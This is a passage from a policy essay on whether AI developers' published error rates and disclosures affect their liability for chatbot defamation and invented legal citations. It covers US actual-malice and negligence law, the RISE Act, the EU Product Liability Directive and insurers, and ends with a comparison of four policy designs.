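Public figures in the United States have to prove actual malice, and a general error rate is poor evidence of it. Newspaper editors know they will print some mistakes this year, but that doesn't mean they know today's front page is false. In *Walters*, the court distinguished between knowing that ChatGPT might make a mistake and knowing that "the specific challenged output itself", as quoted by AEI, was probably false.

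The court took a similar view of negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. The court replied that this would be strict liability, because no developer, however careful, could then operate a language model without being liable. Under that reasoning, publishing an error rate doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

The example of the 1,000 applicants shows that there is something in between:

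| What the developer knows | What that implies about one accusation | Likely use in an American court |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% of answers about applicants are wrong | Very little | Weak evidence of fault |
| 71% of its criminal accusations are false | It is probably false | Evidence for a negligence claim, but largely untested for actual malice |
| This accusation against this man is false | It is false | Strong evidence of actual malice, if the staff responsible could have blocked it and didn't |

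The middle row is the hardest case because a developer that knows most accusations of this kind are false seems to know that the next one probably will be too, yet it could answer that nobody at the company knew the next accusation existed. The NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* raises the concern that a rule based on what staff know in real time would leave victims without a remedy even if a company was fully aware that its chatbot kept repeating the same accusation. The center's legal clinic also rejects Walters's position, which it thinks would make generative AI almost impossible to release, and looks to other areas of law for a middle way.

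Published failure modes could be more useful to a private individual, who usually needs to prove only negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy, for example, examines OpenAI's 100-page safety document for GPT-4, which covers many kinds of harm, and suggests that AI companies may not have considered damage to people's reputations. A victim can therefore cite a model card as proof that the company knew about a danger if the card mentions it, or as a sign of carelessness if it doesn't.

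A mandatory standard test could also supply the kind of evidence Walters lacked. He offered nothing to show what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done. If published results showed that a rival's chatbot invented crimes for two applicants in 1,000 and OpenAI's did so for ten, a claimant would at least have a comparison. OpenAI could reply that the rival's chatbot answers fewer questions, so the test would also need to report how often each chatbot declines to answer. A developer with one of the lowest rates could use the same figures to show that it had taken care.

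### Can a chatbot confess?

Robby Starbuck has tried to prove what Google knew by asking its chatbot. According to Adams, he alleges in his complaint that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If that were true, the false statements would be deliberate, and actual malice would be much easier to prove.

Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced the answer, but Adams was unwilling to assume that at such an early stage. She thought it possible that Google had built the AI to defame people like Starbuck, and that the AI had found this out by examining its own programming and reported it accurately. She called the theory sensational but let it count in Starbuck's favour until both sides had gathered evidence.

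The Volokh Conspiracy calls these supposed admissions "red herrings", and this seems right. A language model doesn't normally have access to its developer's emails or private design decisions. The chatbot generated the confession the same way it generated Starbuck's fictitious ex-wife. One could test this by asking it, in the same words, whether Google had built it to harm someone who doesn't exist. If it confessed to that too, the first confession would be worthless as evidence.

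Even an accurate confession wouldn't by itself show what the people responsible for the statements knew. The confession may have helped Starbuck mainly by getting him to the stage where he can demand Google's internal records.

### Did error rates sway the Munich judges?

The Munich judgment does not mention a 9% error rate for Google's Gemini 3 or a Pew survey on how rarely people click on source links. TBS Graduates' *'Nobody needs AI to search the internet,' German court rules* includes both in "data cited in the case". Such coverage gives the impression that published error rates have already helped to decide a case.

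*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) cites the error rate as background and attributes it to an analysis by the start-up Oumi for The New York Times. Oumi found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but that the linked sources didn't support 56% of those correct answers, or about 51% of all answers. TBS Graduates restated this as source links being inaccurate 56% of the time.

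The judges didn't need an average accuracy rate, because they could compare the claims about two publishers with the pages Google had linked. Even a 99.9% accuracy rate would not have made those claims true. An average might matter more in a case about whether Google had designed AI Overviews carefully enough.

### Will developers test less?

Polinsky and Shavell showed that a firm may test less if it has to publish whatever it finds. Lawsuits can also discourage testing, even without a duty to publish, because claimants can demand internal test results. A developer that has never measured how often its model falsely accuses people of crimes has no damaging figure to hand over. Ignorance is not a complete defence, since the US Supreme Court has held that purposeful avoidance of the truth can support a finding of actual malice. But it is hard to prove that a company skipped a test to avoid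 learning the result.

Hospitals face a similar problem when they investigate their own mistakes. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US hospitals can send analyses of errors to approved safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses. The protection doesn't cover medical records, so patients can still obtain the facts of the case.

There is little good evidence that this kind of protection makes hospitals investigate more. Most states had long protected peer review, in which doctors assess their colleagues' work. In 1999, the lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared states and found no sign that stronger protection led hospitals to report more disciplinary action against doctors. But disciplinary reports are an imperfect measure of this, because a good review may end in better training instead of punishment.

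The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation when it thought it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study covered one organisation and had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Michigan's disclosures also came with offers of compensation, which publishing a hallucination rate doesn't involve. Still, the result counts against the assumption that admitting mistakes must lead to more lawsuits.

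A compulsory standard test would partly solve the problem, because developers could not avoid a bad score by declining to test. But fear of lawsuits could still discourage them from voluntarily looking for faults that no standard test covers.

Lawmakers could copy the distinction that hospitals use, letting claimants use the standard scores, the false outputs and any complaints the developer had received, but keeping the developer's voluntary analysis of why the errors happened out of court. Victims would lose some valuable evidence, and the hospital research doesn't show that they would get more safety in return. American courts already apply a narrower protection, under which claimants generally can't use improvements made after an injury to prove that the defendant had been negligent. That should cover a warning added to a model card after somebody complains, but not one published before.

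### The RISE Act's bargain

A law could also remove the threat of lawsuits for developers that disclose enough. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (S. 2081), would do this for AI tools that licensed professionals use. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, receives an invented case and cites it in court. The judge fines the lawyer, and the client loses $100,000. Whether the developer would be immune depends on several clauses.

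The bill's definition of "error" covers false, misleading, fabricated or incomplete output "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", as well as failure at a task that the product presents itself as able to do. An invented case easily qualifies. Foreseeable harm usually helps the victim in a negligence claim, but here it helps the developer qualify for the immunity.

Before releasing the product, the developer must publish a model card covering topics such as evaluation methods, performance metrics and limitations. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". The developer must also publish the model specification, which includes hidden instructions and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. It can redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justifies each redaction in writing.

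Like other disclosure rules, these conditions don't require accuracy, and the bill doesn't name a factuality test. If every developer publishes vague model cards, matching one's peers won't be hard. The model specification might reveal more about honesty than the metrics do, for example if it showed that raters had to prefer a confident guess to "I don't know".

The developer must also give professionals "clear and conspicuous" documentation of known limitations and failure modes. If it knows that the model invents cases, a sentence on page 155 of a system card probably wouldn't be enough. Because the requirement covers only known problems, a developer that hasn't tested for them has less to disclose.

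The developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. VentureBeat (2025) reports that a developer that misses this deadline loses its immunity, but the bill also requires that the missing update cause a harm after the deadline. Suppose the developer discovers on 1 March that its model invents bankruptcy cases, and never updates its documents. If a lawyer files an invented case and suffers the consequences on 20 March, this clause doesn't remove the immunity. If both happen on 10 April, it does, but only if the lawyer or client can show that an update would have prevented the harm, which a lawyer who never reads model cards would struggle to do.

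Immunity doesn't cover reckless or wilful misconduct, and the bill leaves state-law claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation in place. The developer could still be liable if it advertised "reliable legal research" while its own tests showed that a third of citations were false. But its disclosures would make recklessness harder to prove, since it could say it had warned the lawyer.

The immunity applies only when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. It would cover the lawyer's use of the chatbot, but not its use by someone preparing their own case without a lawyer. It also wouldn't apply if an ordinary employer asked about the Norwegian applicant, so the applicant's claim against the developer would survive.

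### Who pays for the invented case?

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Lummis's office, argues that differing state liability rules discourage investment in AI for professionals. The bill would give developers predictable rules and give professionals the information they need to choose a tool, while keeping professionals responsible for their advice.

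For invented citations, it is fairly sensible to leave the checking to lawyers. If 2% of a model's citations are false and errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one false citation. The lawyer can look up all ten in perhaps 20 minutes, while the developer may find it very hard to eliminate the last 2%. Courts already punish lawyers who file invented cases, and Blanchard and colleagues note that courts treat this as a failure to verify, not as an excusable fault in the tool.

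Critics are also right that the bill shifts risk to professionals. Suppose that without it, a court would have made the developer pay $30,000 of the client's $100,000 loss and the lawyer $70,000. Under the bill, the lawyer or the lawyer's insurer would probably pay the full amount. Some AI errors are also much harder to detect than a false citation. A radiologist can't always see a tumour that a program has missed, and a published average doesn't show which scans the program got wrong.

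The worst case is a patient whose doctor used an AI tool with reasonable care but was still misled. The doctor wasn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient may recover nothing. A safe harbour could avoid this by requiring the developer to pay into a compensation fund, but the bill doesn't require this.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office, tentatively endorsed the bill, according to VentureBeat. He worried that thirty days could be too long in a crisis, that developers might redact too much, and that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret. The last concern is the most serious for our comparison because the value of immunity depends on how much liability the developer expects. In the earlier estimate, a developer expected to pay $400,000 a year for 10,000 false accusations. If it valued the secrecy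 of its instructions at $10 million, it would forgo immunity and keep them secret. Immunity is therefore a strong incentive to disclose only where lawsuits are already a serious threat.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU is making some lawsuits easier while also requiring disclosure. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

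Under the directive, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

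A developer therefore can't safely withhold its error data in court, and warnings help it less than they helped OpenAI in Georgia. Under the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

But the directive doesn't cover most of the falsehoods in this comparison. It allows compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't list damage to reputation, and purely financial losses don't qualify. The Norwegian might have a claim if the murder story caused him medically recognised depression, but not if it only made an employer think less of him. A business that lost customers, or the client who lost $100,000 over the invented case, would have to rely on national law instead.

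Even a patient injured by a wrong dose faces a difficulty, because the preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would surely cite this case. The patient could reply that the defect is in the software that composed the advice, and that a newspaper contains no such software.

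A company could complete every document that the EU's AI Act requires and still lose a case like the one in Munich, because the Act's disclosure rules don't offer immunity in return for compliance. LG München I noted that the Act's complaints procedure exists alongside people's other legal remedies.

### Error data from courts and insurers

Lawsuits can produce disclosure. In American discovery, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. Starbuck can now ask about things a model card would almost entirely omit: who at Google read his two letters, what they did about them, and what the company's tests showed.

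The public may never see it, though. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential, and many cases settle first, as Starbuck's did against Meta. Others go to arbitration, where the public can't follow the evidence. Haynes Boone describes how Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million after Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Microsoft had the dispute moved to arbitration.

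Insurers also have a reason to ask for error rates before anyone gets hurt. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a model performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer needs a reliable test at the start and another after a claim. If premiums rise with the error rate, a developer or hospital pays for a bad model every year, not only after a rare lawsuit.

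Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Published error rates might make insurers more willing to provide cover, but only if the rates predict claims. A quiz score is a poor measure of how often a model defames people, so an insurer would want data on accusations, complaints and payouts, which it would probably keep private.

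### Four ways to combine them

In an earlier example, a $2 million filter would save a developer only $400,000 in damages, because just one victim in ten sued. Now suppose a disclosure mandate is in force, and the filter would also improve the developer's published score and bring in $1.5 million from customers. Suppose too the published figures would help victims prove their cases, doubling the number who successfully claim.

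| Design | Gain from customers | Damages avoided | Total | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | $1.5 million | $0 | $1.5 million | No |
| Liability alone | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Disclosure in exchange for immunity | $1.5 million | $0 | $1.5 million | No |
| Disclosure with liability kept | $1.5 million | $800,000 | $2.3 million | Yes |

The developer buys the filter only under the last design, and that result depends on how courts treat the published score. If courts accepted the score as a warning to users and the number of successful claims halved, the filter would save only $200,000 in damages. Its total benefit would then be $1.7 million, too little for the developer to buy it. If customers cared enough to bring in $3 million, disclosure alone would be enough under any of the three designs that include it.

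The designs also differ in what they offer victims. The Norwegian would have no remedy under disclosure alone, while liability alone would let him sue but leave him to find out for himself whether the developer knew about the problem. A general version of the RISE Act would take away his claim in exchange for the developer releasing documents, which he had no reason to read. Combining disclosure with liability would give him a claim and better evidence to support it, but developers may do less voluntary testing as a result.

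That risk seems manageable if the standard test is compulsory, so combining disclosure with liability looks like the best of the four options for people who never chose to use the chatbot. The bargain in the RISE Act is easier to defend for professionals who can easily check the output, as long as somebody still compensates the client. In either case, the law should specify that a published score doesn't excuse a false statement, and that a score above zero isn't enough to prove negligence. A specific warning should count in the developer's favour if the reader saw it beside the false statement, because it gives the reader a chance to avoid the mistake.
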